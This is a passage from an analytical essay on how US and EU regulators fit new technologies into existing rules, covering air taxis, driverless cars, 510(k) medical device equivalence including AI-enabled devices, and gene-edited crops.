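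The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2023 that the FAA had made limited progress over more than four years in choosing a certification route, and that its eventual change of course surprised the industry. FLYING reports that the agency had to reissue the agreed list of requirements for aircraft from Joby, Archer and Lilium, and make minor changes for two other designs. Developers told the auditors they worried about meeting their schedules, and some feared that a delay in the United States would disrupt their plans in other countries.

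The setback to the operating rules was probably greater. FAA began work in 2017 on a rule to let powered-lift aircraft carry passengers commercially. It dropped the work in 2021, when it was trying to abolish the category, and had to start again in 2022. Technical staff told the auditors that finishing the first attempt would have kept the agency on schedule. The rules for pilots were circular, because civilians needed experience in civilian powered-lift aircraft to qualify and FAA had not certified any. Revolution.Aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways* describes a "decline in morale" among some FAA staff and an impasse within the agency over the rules.

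FAA denied that its internal discussions had harmed the developers' programmes. The audit is better evidence of the agency's years of indecision than of their effect, because much of it rests on interviews with people who had lost an argument or feared a delay, and the aircraft were still in development. But FAA's reply does not account for the operating rules, which the agency needed regardless of which aircraft was ready first.

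According to the legal news site Mondaq, many of the proposed amendments were largely technical changes to make sure that existing operating rules covered powered-lift aircraft. The FAA issued the final rule on pilots and operations in October 2024, and guidance on certifying the aircraft followed in 2025. Certification may still be slow. Some people GAO interviewed expected that approving each design separately would take too long if manufacturers submitted many different ones.

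### When the driver is software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars in the United States but does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and NHTSA tests some of them to check. In November 2015 Google asked the agency how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals, when the regulations define the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system".

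Google suggested that NHTSA could treat the rules that mention a driver as irrelevant to the car, treat the software as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the front left seat as the driver. NHTSA (2016) chose the software because no occupant could drive the car. It said the driver was best understood as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It warned that this "does not end the inquiry", because Google still had to show that the software met standards meant for a human.

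Some standards require the main brakes to work "by means of a foot control" and the headlamp switch to respond to a movement of the driver's hand or foot. Google's software could not meet these requirements because it had no hands or feet. NHTSA accepted that the software might brake perfectly well, but concluded that an interpretation could not override plain wording. An agency may use an interpretation to clarify a term, but changing a requirement takes rulemaking, with a published proposal and public comment.

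Other standards fitted the software in principle, but NHTSA had no way to check compliance. A car must give its driver a view to the rear, and NHTSA agreed that software could receive this view through sensors. However, it had no test to show whether the sensors gave the software as much information as mirrors give a person. The test for stability control, which helps to prevent skids, measures the angle of the steering wheel, so it cannot be run as written on a car without one. Deleting that measurement would not help, because the test needs some way of producing the same manoeuvre each time. NHTSA designs test procedures to reproduce realistic driving and to control variables that could distort the result (Federal Register, 2020).

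In a few cases, treating software as the driver removed a protection. Cars must have a seat-belt warning at the driver's seat, but if the driver is software, that rule no longer protects the occupants, who could be sitting anywhere. NHTSA recommended a warning for every occupied seat but could not require one by interpreting the existing rule. It also questioned whether such a car needed windscreen wipers, and was willing to let Google treat the left side as the "driver's side" by custom. The letter shows the range of ways a rule's wording can relate to its purpose, which makes it more useful than its headline finding that software can be a driver.

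### Exemptions and new standards for driverless cars

NHTSA told Google it could either wait for new standards or apply for an exemption by showing that its design was as safe as one that complied. In 2022 the agency adapted its crash-protection rules for vehicles without manual controls. But it did not propose dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars until June 2026, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports, more than ten years after the letter to Google.

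In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said he would "absolutely" consider ending requirements for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). The agency had agreed in 2016 that no standard expressly requires one. Standards can still require a wheel indirectly, because a car without one cannot go through a test that measures the wheel's angle. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, describes an October proposal to amend the lighting standard for automated vehicles.

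Exemptions moved a little faster. In August 2025 NHTSA allowed Zoox, which Amazon owns, to demonstrate robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. In July 2026 it gave Zoox the first exemption to run such vehicles commercially. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years (Roy, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*), the most the law allows for an exemption of this kind. Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year (ABC News, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*), so exemptions can't replace amended standards for long.

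To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find the Zoox vehicle as safe as one that met the waived standards. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded those requirements, but that the agency still needed to confirm that the driving software would work properly. The agency required Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops, and said it would adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behaved.

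Morrison's reservation concerns the main hazard of a driverless car, that it might drive badly. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of how agencies keep up with new technology, helps to explain why the standards he had just waived do not address this. Under American law, it says, NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers, who must pass a driving test. When the driver is a piece of equipment, it is part of the vehicle, but the federal standards have no equivalent of that test. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and Morrison said in July that it was working on performance requirements. Until it finishes them, a car could meet every standard on brakes, lamps and mirrors and still misjudge a junction.

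### "The words cover it, so the rules fit"

People who want to keep an existing framework often move straight from coverage to adequacy. The same inference appears in arguments about general-purpose AI, among people who point out that existing laws already cover its uses. With its missing steps restored, the argument runs as follows:

1. The legal definition includes the technology.
2. The agency has written rules for that kind of product.
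3. The product can comply with the rules, and the agency can check that it does.
4. A product that complies is safe from the hazards that the technology brings.

Conclusion: the existing rules are adequate.

*Huerta v. Pirker* established only that drones meet the legal definition of aircraft. Air taxis met the definition of powered-lift, but that category had hardly any rules. Google's driverless car could not comply with the brake standard, and NHTSA could not check the car's substitute for mirrors. Even a vehicle that complies with every standard can be dangerous on the road, because the standards do not cover how well it drives.

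These failures have different consequences. A company whose product cannot comply has to ask the agency for an exemption or a new rule, so the agency learns of the problem, and the result is usually delay. If the product complies but brings a hazard that the rules don't cover, the company has no reason to ask for anything, and the agency may learn of the hazard only from accidents. The claim that compliance means safety therefore deserves the most scrutiny, but it often gets less than the definition does, because lawyers can argue about a definition without test data.

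Judge Geraghty made the same inference in reverse, concluding that a model could not be an aircraft because he thought it absurd to apply aviation rules to a paper plane. That follows only if the rules must suit everything the definition covers. The board recognized that a device could be an aircraft even if some aircraft rules did not suit it. The board's approach is also the safer way to read a statute, because Geraghty's reading would have left the FAA unable to use its reckless-flying rule against someone who aimed a drone at a pedestrian.

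A defender of the argument could claim only that a broad definition lets the agency act at once, and that a general duty of care is enough until there are better rules. This was fairly reasonable for drones like Pirker's, because one operator flew one light machine and the cause of any injury would have been obvious. It is less reasonable for a fleet of thousands of cars running the same software, where one fault could injure many people before an investigator found it.

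## Whether a product is equivalent to one already accepted: medical devices

FDA reviews most new medical devices by comparing each with a device already on sale, whereas NHTSA judges a car against a written list of requirements. The company names an earlier device, called the predicate, and tries to show that its own is "substantially equivalent". *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), which defends this system, reports that about 98% of devices needing premarket review take this route, known as 510(k).

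The device statute requires a new device to be compared with one already accepted in three respects: the intended use, the technology, and the questions the technology raises about safety and effectiveness. Specifying these respects meets Goodman's requirement for judgments of similarity.

### The test, step by step

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) tells reviewers to answer these questions in order:

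1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It may be a device sold before 28 May 1976, one that FDA has moved down from the highest risk class, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, they are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness?
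5. If they do not, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

A device fails if it has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises a different safety question, however similar it is otherwise. This strictness is sensible when one difference can injure a patient. A company that fails only at the last step can return with better data.

A device's intended use is its general purpose, while its indications are the particular diseases and patients it is for. A new indication can be close enough to the old ones to leave the intended use unchanged, but FDA gives an example of one that is not. A company with clearance for a device that destroys heart tissue wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology is similar, but the treatment requires long lines of scar in a maze-like pattern, which could block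 the heart's normal signals. The device might also make the scars without curing the patient. FDA would therefore require full premarket approval.

The fourth step is harder to apply. FDA defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. A laser that replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos fails this step because its heat might harm the embryo, which was not a concern with the mechanical tool. When a knee implant gets a new coating, reviewers still ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed, as they did with the old one, so the implant goes on to the comparison of data.

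A reviewer who asks general questions will find few differences between a new device and an accepted one. "Does the tool damage the embryo?" applies to both the blade and the laser, while "does heat damage the embryo?" applies only to the laser. FDA says that it rarely rejects a device at this step and that only about a tenth of its refusals rest on a new intended use. Most refusals must therefore come from the lack of a valid predicate or from weak data.

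A company may cite several predicates if they all have the same intended use. For example, a new dialysis catheter might combine the outer part of one model with the tip of another. A company may not take the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. Without this rule, it could combine devices to claim a precedent for almost any new product.

### Devices without a predicate

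A device that fails the equivalence test for any reason other than its data falls into class III, the highest of three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls written for their type. Class III devices usually need full premarket approval.

That would be excessive for a new but fairly harmless product, so Congress created the De Novo route, which FDA used for the connected infusion pump. The company asks FDA to put the device in class I or II and to set any special controls the device needs. Since 2012, companies have been able to apply directly, without first submitting a 510(k) and failing.

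A line of products that starts with a De Novo device has a sound basis because FDA has examined the first device on its own merits and recorded its risks. Many older lines began with a device that qualified only because it was on sale in May 1976.

### Why closeness does not carry over

Closeness, unlike equality, is not transitive. A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an implant fails in 2% of patients within five years, and that the tests used to compare models cannot detect a 10% relative increase in failures. If each new model fails 10% more often than the one before, it still passes. The failure rate after n new models is 2% × 1.1ⁿ, so it reaches 3.2% with the fifth successor and 5.2% with the tenth, more than two and a half times the original rate, even though every reviewer applied the test correctly.

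In practice, companies also improve their products, so good and bad changes will partly cancel out. But the 510(k) test does not ensure this, and a company has more reason to look for an improvement it can advertise than for a slow rise in failures that will take five years to appear.

A chain of predicates can also hide a change in kind. Once FDA has cleared a device with a new feature, later devices can use it as their predicate. Questions about the feature then apply to the predicate too, so they no longer count as "different". If reviewers missed a hazard in the first device with the feature, reviewers of later devices have a formal reason not to look for it.

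A company that modifies its own device must compare it with the version FDA last cleared. When seeking a new clearance, however, it may compare the device with almost any class I or II device on the market. FDA notes that companies often choose recently cleared ones, so there is no fixed baseline across successive clearances.

The first device in the chain matters as much as the chain's length. Knowing that a new device is as safe as its predicate is useful only if somebody knows how safe the predicate is. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market while FDA sorted them into classes by type. Some had been used successfully for decades, but many had never been through a clinical trial.

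### Surgical mesh

Surgeons had repaired hernias with synthetic mesh since the 1950s, and FDA placed surgical mesh in class II in 1988. Manufacturers then adapted it to treat stress incontinence in women and pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, womb or bowel sags into the vagina. FDA cleared the first mesh for stress incontinence in 1996 and the first specifically for prolapse in 2002, with earlier meshes serving as predicates.

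The mesh was already familiar from use elsewhere in the body. Surgeons inserted many of the prolapse products through the vaginal wall, where mesh could wear through the tissue and cause pain, bleeding and infection. FDA's 2014 guidance lists a change in the part of the body where a device is used among the changes most likely to create a new intended use. A reviewer who described the product as "mesh to support weak tissue" would have concluded that its use was the same in the abdomen and the pelvis.

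In 2011 FDA warned that serious complications from vaginal prolapse mesh were not rare, and in 2012 it began ordering manufacturers to study their products. It moved the mesh to class III in 2016. In April 2019, 17 years after first clearing a mesh for prolapse, it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not provided reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. The completed studies later found that repairs with and without mesh had similar results after three years, but only the women with mesh faced the risk of it wearing through tissue.

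Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen incontinence sling in 1999 after the material eroded through patients' tissue. By then FDA had already cleared another company's sling with ProteGen as its predicate, and that sling became a predicate for others. The company's recall did not disqualify ProteGen or the later slings as predicates, because by statute a device loses that status only if FDA itself removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded.

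Yet the second sling did well in later clinical trials, and slings of its type are still sold in the United States. Surgeons had to test the sling to learn how good it was, because neither ProteGen's clearance nor its failure showed whether the second sling was safe.

### Metal-on-metal hips

In most artificial hips, a metal or ceramic ball turns in a plastic socket. Manufacturers also made hips with a metal ball in a metal socket, hoping they would wear more slowly. Some were already on sale in 1976, and FDA put them in class III. Devices of this kind could still use the 510(k) route until the agency formally called for full approval applications. FDA did not do this for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

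DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its metal-on-metal ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Data from a British registry of joint replacements had shown that roughly one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Metal debris from the joint could inflame and destroy the surrounding tissue. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, cites metal-on-metal hips as a case where failing to appreciate the differences between successive devices had disastrous effects on patients.

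The equivalence test was only partly to blame. The law already put these hips in the class that normally requires full approval, but for decades FDA left open an exception that let them be sold on the basis of equivalence. If FDA had closed the exception sooner, it would have demanded clinical evidence for each design, even under the same definition of equivalence.

The hips also show why the comparison of data can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. People had long asked whether artificial hips wear, loosen or irritate tissue, but a convincing answer took years of use in patients and could not come from tests on a laboratory machine.

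### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. Its committee reported in July 2011, in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, that the route could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, though it did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe. The committee thought reform would not fix the screening problem while the legal standard was equivalence to earlier devices, many of which nobody had systematically assessed. It advised FDA to put its resources into a new framework that combined premarket review with better supervision after sale.

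Jeffrey Shuren, who then led FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not believe the 510(k) route should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it. The 2014 guidance kept the route, and FDA described it as a clarification that made no significant changes to policy. In it, FDA argued that safety and effectiveness underlie every finding of equivalence. The agency relies in part on its earlier determination that the predicate was safe and effective, and asks for more evidence the more the new device differs from the predicate.

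This answer is good when the earlier determination rested on evidence about the device, as it does after a De Novo review, but weak when that determination was itself a comparison with another device, in a chain going back to a product on sale in 1976. The committee was right about the logic, but that doesn't mean FDA should require every company to prove safety from the beginning, because most new devices differ little from their predicates. A company that lengthens a catheter by two centimetres would learn almost nothing from a new trial of whether catheters work, and the patients in the trial would bear its risks.

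One of FDA's examples suggests how to limit drift without abandoning comparison. A company with a new blood glucose meter tests its readings against a laboratory instrument traceable to an international standard. The predicate went through the same test. If each generation of meters is a little less accurate than the last, the decline will be visible because every company has measured error against the same standard. This works for glucose because a laboratory can measure the true level in minutes. A hip implant would need a registry that follows patients for ten years, and a company that wants to sell its hip this year cannot wait for the result.

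### AI-enabled devices

FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by early autumn 2026, according to a government spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the number above 1,600. Most analyse medical images. Of the 691 on FDA's list by July 2023, 668 (96.7%) came through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and 3 through full approval. Mesko reports that 510(k) is still the most common route.

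About a third of the AI devices on the 510(k) route originated from devices without AI, which the equivalence test easily permits. Suppose an older program marks suspicious spots on a chest scan using rules an engineer wrote, and a new one does so after training on a million scans. Reviewers judge both by how many tumours they miss and how many false alarms they raise. But the trained program may do badly on scans from a type of machine that was rare in its training data, and a good average score can hide this. A reviewer could treat this weakness as a different question of safety or effectiveness, or could keep the device on the 510(k) route and demand more varied test data.

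Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for evidence on every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. He found registered prospective trials for 34 of them and, for three, studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. His search may have missed trials that did not name the device, and some products hardly need a trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, mainly has to measure it correctly. But when software changes whom doctors treat, neither its accuracy nor a comparison with an earlier program that nobody tested on outcomes establishes that patients benefit.

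### Agreeing to changes in advance

A company may want to retrain an AI device every few months. Ordinarily, it must decide each time whether the change needs a new submission and, if so, wait for FDA's decision. A predetermined change control plan lets the company describe expected changes in its original submission and make them later without a new one, as DiAngelo (2024) explains in *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA's legal framework?* Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

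The plan has to state which changes the company will make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. The maker of the chest-scan program might propose retraining it on images from two more brands of scanner. It would specify the test images, the lowest acceptable detection rate for each brand, and what it will do if the new version does not meet those rates. If the retrained program passes, the company can release it. The plan could not extend the program from tumours to fractures, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

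FDA thus reviews a method for changing the device instead of reviewing every change. The agency decides earlier, while it can still refuse, but it relies on the company to foresee how retraining could cause harm. To guard against drift, the law also requires another company that cites the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under the plan. For changes made under a plan, this gives later comparisons a fixed point, which ordinary chains of predicates lack.

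### Generative AI and intended use

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and the same system can answer many kinds of request. FDA raised the subject at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. In its briefing paper, quoted by DiAngelo, the agency warned that such systems can "make it difficult to determine the bounds of a product's intended use".

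It can be unclear whether a product is a medical device at all, even before anyone looks for a predicate, the accepted device it would be compared with. US law defines a medical device by its intended use, and Congress has excluded some software from the definition, including certain administrative tools and patient records. In FDA's example, a program meant only to summarise a patient's visit invents a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. Its maker intended a note-taking tool, which may be outside FDA's authority, but the program produced what a diagnostic device would. DiAngelo points out that this could happen without the agency knowing.

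The 510(k) test also depends heavily on a device's intended use, which reviewers determine mainly from the proposed labelling. If FDA thinks people are likely to use the device for another, harmful purpose, it can clear the device with limitations on the label. This works reasonably well for a scalpel, because the surgeon who reads the label also controls the blade. But patients can ask a chatbot about drug doses despite a warning on its label, and the chatbot may answer.

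The later steps are also harder for generative products. A company can describe the materials and energy source of an embryo laser, but many generative products are built on another firm's general-purpose model. FDA told its advisers that a company that knew little about the underlying model might struggle to describe its own device accurately. Reviewers also cannot compare performance by testing every possible input, because there are too many.

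Some generative products still have precedents. A program that drafts a report from a chest X-ray, for a radiologist to correct, has a narrow task and a familiar standard of accuracy. Equivalence is harder to judge when a product accepts a wider range of requests, or when a patient is more likely to act on an answer nobody has checked.

### FDA's proposals in 2026

In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, on subjects from risk assessment to AI agents. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA's web page introducing the paper, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legislation.

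One idea is a "competency-based assessment", modelled on the way authorities judge doctors. According to MedTech Dive, FDA drew on examinations, supervision and public reporting, and is considering benchmark tests as part of premarket review. A medical board tests a sample of what a new doctor knows and assumes that the rest is of similar quality, rather than comparing the doctor with an earlier one. That assumption is less reliable for software, which may pass a difficult examination and then make a mistake no medical student would make. Even so, testing competence would address the hazard more directly than comparing labels, and it resembles the driving test that federal vehicle standards lack.

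FDA also suggested that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily send it confidential files about their models, which it would use when reviewing devices built on them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to prove its device safe and effective. The proposal would help only if developers took part, and a firm that sells its model to thousands of businesses may see little reason to.

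FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a question with greater consequences for patients. A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Monitoring may reveal failures that no premarket test would have found, but the mesh case shows that an agency can take a long time to act on what it learns.

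The FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices when its spokesperson spoke to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies choosing administrative tasks that do not make their product a device. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent hundreds of comments on the paper. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. If the first generative device is authorised through De Novo or the 510(k) route, later companies will be able to cite it as a predicate, so any hazard its reviewers overlook could go unexamined in later devices too.

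## Whether the method of making a product matters: biotechnology

FDA's device reviewers compare one finished product with another, but biotechnology regulators have argued since the 1970s about whether to decide what they review based on the finished organism or the technique used to make it. Two tomato plants may carry the same gene for resisting a fungus, one because a breeder crossed tomatoes with a wild relative and the other because a laboratory inserted the gene. An agency could review both plants, neither, or only the one made in the laboratory.

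With a product-based trigger, an organism needs review because of what it is or does, for example because it makes a new protein or survives a weedkiller. With a process-based trigger, it needs review because of the technique that produced it. The trigger only determines which organisms are reviewed, so an agency can select organisms by technique and then judge each one by its traits.

### The argument for each trigger

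The argument for a product-based trigger runs as follows:

1. A crop or animal does harm through its traits, such as a poison in its leaves or an ability to spread as a weed.
2. Breeders can often produce the same trait by several techniques.
3. Once an agency knows the traits, the technique tells it nothing more about the harm.

Conclusion: the agency should choose what to review by its traits.

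Ordinary breeding provides good evidence for the first two premises. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 after conventional crosses, and withdrew it a few years later because it contained too much of the natural poisons that make green potatoes dangerous. A process-based trigger aimed at genetic engineering would not have applied to it. Breeders have also produced weedkiller-tolerant crops both with and without inserted genes, and in either case a farmer who sprays the same chemical every year favours the weeds that survive it.

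The argument for a process-based trigger starts from what an agency can know:

1. A technique determines which mistakes are possible, and a new technique can add mistakes that older ones could not make.
2. Some of these mistakes do not show up in the traits that the developer meant to change and therefore measured.
3. Before anyone has tested the organism thoroughly, the agency can know the technique but not all the traits.

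Conclusion: the agency should choose what to review by technique, at least until it has experience with that technique.

These arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest. The third premise of the product argument holds only if the agency already knows all the relevant traits, but a trigger has to select products for review before the review can reveal those traits. Until then, the technique is evidence about traits that nobody has measured. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the new technique causes harmful mistakes more often than the old ones, which researchers can investigate. If it does not, the process argument fails, so a process-based trigger should be temporary, although statutes rarely include an expiry date.

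### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In July 1974, soon after the first recombinant DNA experiments, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone some kinds of experiment, including putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and the signatories feared that an altered strain might escape and spread. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976.

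The guidelines used a process-based trigger, meaning they covered experiments because they used recombinant DNA. They prohibited some of these experiments and required the rest to take place under one of four levels of physical containment, often with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had fallen ill, but the scientists wanted controls because they could not estimate the risk.

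NIH began to relax the rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions. Several kinds of evidence supported the change. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain, K-12, and it soon disappeared from their guts. Infectious disease specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a strain that could cause an epidemic. Biologists discovered that same year that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium with an animal gene will often fail to make the protein.

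NIH scientists tested the fear by inserting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours, into *E. coli* and giving the living bacteria to mice. In results published in 1979, the bacteria rarely if ever infected mice with polyoma, although a tiny dose of the virus itself is enough to do so. This was much better evidence than the absence of accidents, which could have been due to the containment that laboratories were working under.

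NIH also relaxed the rules more broadly than the evidence covered. Most of the evidence came from one weak strain of one bacterium. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the specialists had concentrated on epidemics and paid less attention to the danger to laboratory workers. None of the evidence addressed the release of altered organisms into fields, which regulators had to consider next. The original caution was still reasonable, because it delayed some researchers by only a few years and NIH could loosen the rules without asking Congress to change the law.

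### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

In June 1986, the White House decided that the United States did not need a new law for biotechnology. Its *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* assigned products to existing statutes according to their use. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) would regulate possible plant pests, the EPA pesticides and certain microbes, and the FDA food and medicines. A maize plant that makes its own insecticide can therefore come under all three agencies.

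The policy was to regulate products, but the wording of older laws still made the method matter. USDA's authority was over plant pests, so its 1987 rules covered an engineered plant mainly if the developer had used DNA from a listed pest. Many developers had, because a common way of inserting genes relies on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. The company Scotts instead used a "gene gun" to fire DNA into the cells of Kentucky bluegrass, making it tolerant to weedkiller without any pest DNA. USDA decided in 2011 that its engineering rules did not cover the grass.

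Neither argument supports this result. The bacterial DNA has little effect on whether a tolerant grass becomes a weed, and a gene gun inserts DNA no more accurately than *Agrobacterium* does. The rule followed the limits of USDA's authority over pests, much as the EPA's rule on nanomaterials followed a chemist's definition of a substance.

FDA applies an even less obvious law to genetically engineered animals, and since 2009 has regulated their altered DNA as a new animal drug. *Genomic and phenotypic analyses of six offspring of a genome-edited hornless bull* (Young, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) explains that the statute defines drugs to include articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. A breeder who alters structure or function by choosing an animal's parents needs no drug approval, so in practice the technique determines whether approval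 is needed.

Canada came closer to basing the decision to review on the product alone. It reviews "plants with novel traits" regardless of technique, including weedkiller-tolerant crops produced without inserted genes. But novelty is hard to define, since every new variety differs somehow from the last. A developer always knows whether it used a gene gun, but may disagree in good faith with the regulator about whether a somewhat hardier wheat is novel.

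### Substantial equivalence of foods

In 1993, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, proposed comparing a modified food with a conventional one. If the two were substantially equivalent, regulators could treat the new food like the old one for safety. The term came from US medical device law. Food reviews usually avoid the long chains of predicates (earlier products used for comparison) found in device reviews, because they compare the new food with a crop that people have eaten for generations.

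The developer of a modified crop grows it beside a close conventional relative and measures nutrients, natural poisons and known allergens in both. If the only difference is an added protein, the safety tests focus on that protein. This comparison works well when scientists know what to look for. In the 1990s, the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a gene from Brazil nuts to soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Researchers tested the beans against blood serum from people allergic to Brazil nuts. Most samples reacted, and the company abandoned the product.

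Millstone, Brunner and Mayer called the concept of substantial equivalence "pseudo-scientific" in *Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'* (*Nature*, 1999). They argued that nobody had defined how much difference was too much, so officials could call almost any product equivalent. They also argued that chemical similarity does not show that a food is harmless, and that the concept gave companies an excuse to skip biological and toxicological tests.

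Millstone and colleagues wanted regulators to test genetically modified foods more like new chemicals. Their main example was a soybean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. Its developer, Monsanto, had used beans from unsprayed plants to demonstrate equivalence to ordinary soybeans, although farmers would buy the seed so they could spray the crop.

Officials at the OECD replied in *Nature* that equivalence was a tool for organising a safety assessment and did not replace one. Plant scientists added that conventional crops vary widely in composition and had never undergone such tests. In the same year, Monsanto scientists published an analysis that found sprayed beans comparable to conventional ones. This answered the specific complaint about soybeans, but only because someone had noticed that the first comparison used the wrong crop.

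Testing whole foods the way chemicals are tested also has a serious problem. Toxicologists often set the acceptable daily intake of an additive at a hundredth of the highest dose that does animals no harm. Even if rats ate only soybeans or only potatoes and stayed healthy, this rule would limit the food to about 1% of a person's diet. Rats fed only one food also become ill from poor nutrition, which can hide the effects of a poison or be mistaken for them.

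However, the critics were right about the decision rule. A comparison can show where two foods differ, but a finding of equivalence is a poor reason to stop testing unless the measurements could have detected the harm in question. In 2000, expert advice from the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization described the comparison as a starting point for assessment, which is a better and more modest use of it than the 1993 wording suggested.

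### The National Academies' review of modified crops

Twenty years of farming engineered crops commercially allowed a more direct test of the fear that inserting genes causes hidden harm. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed more than 900 research publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated evidence that foods from the engineered crops then on sale were less safe than conventional ones.

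The committee examined chemical analyses and animal feeding studies. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten engineered foods since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people had eaten little of them. The patterns did not suggest that the foods had increased cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies. Such comparisons would probably reveal a large rise in a common disease but could easily miss a small one, because the two populations also differ in diet, medical care and how doctors diagnose disease. The committee acknowledged that subtle long-term effects are hard to detect and that many of the animal studies were small.

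It found no conclusive evidence that the crops had directly caused environmental problems, but found that weeds resistant to glyphosate had become a major problem for farmers. The tolerant crops encouraged repeated spraying, which caused the resistance. This fits the product argument closely, because the harm came from the trait and how farmers used it, and any equally popular crop with that trait would have had the same effect.

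The committee recommended that regulators choose plants for testing by the novelty of their traits, the potential hazard and people's exposure, regardless of how the developer made them. Its safety findings are weaker support for dropping review altogether, because the crops on sale had already been through company tests and, in most cases, a regulator's assessment. The Brazil nut soybean was not among them because its developer stopped work on it. Most of the planted area also carried just two kinds of trait, weedkiller tolerance and insect resistance, so the good record of those crops is little evidence that a plant engineered to make a medicine would be safe.

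### The European ruling on gene editing

Gene editing made it harder to choose what should trigger regulation, because it can change an organism without leaving any foreign DNA behind. An editing tool such as CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes a small error that disables a gene, or it copies in a sequence that the scientist supplies. Breeders have also used radiation and chemicals since the first half of the twentieth century to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful plants.

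The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) exempted mutagenesis, the deliberate production of mutations. In July 2018, the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record. Plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing therefore needed the full GMO risk assessment and authorisation, even if only a single letter of DNA had been changed. Plants with many random mutations caused by radiation remained exempt.

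The ruling follows from the process argument, though biologists found it absurd. Breeders had decades of experience with irradiated plants and only a few years with CRISPR. The court was also interpreting a statute whose preamble mentioned a long safety record, not deciding which plant was more dangerous. The argument's weakness is that the safety record came from plants that breeders had grown and selected. If that selection kept irradiated plants safe, it could do much the same for edited ones.

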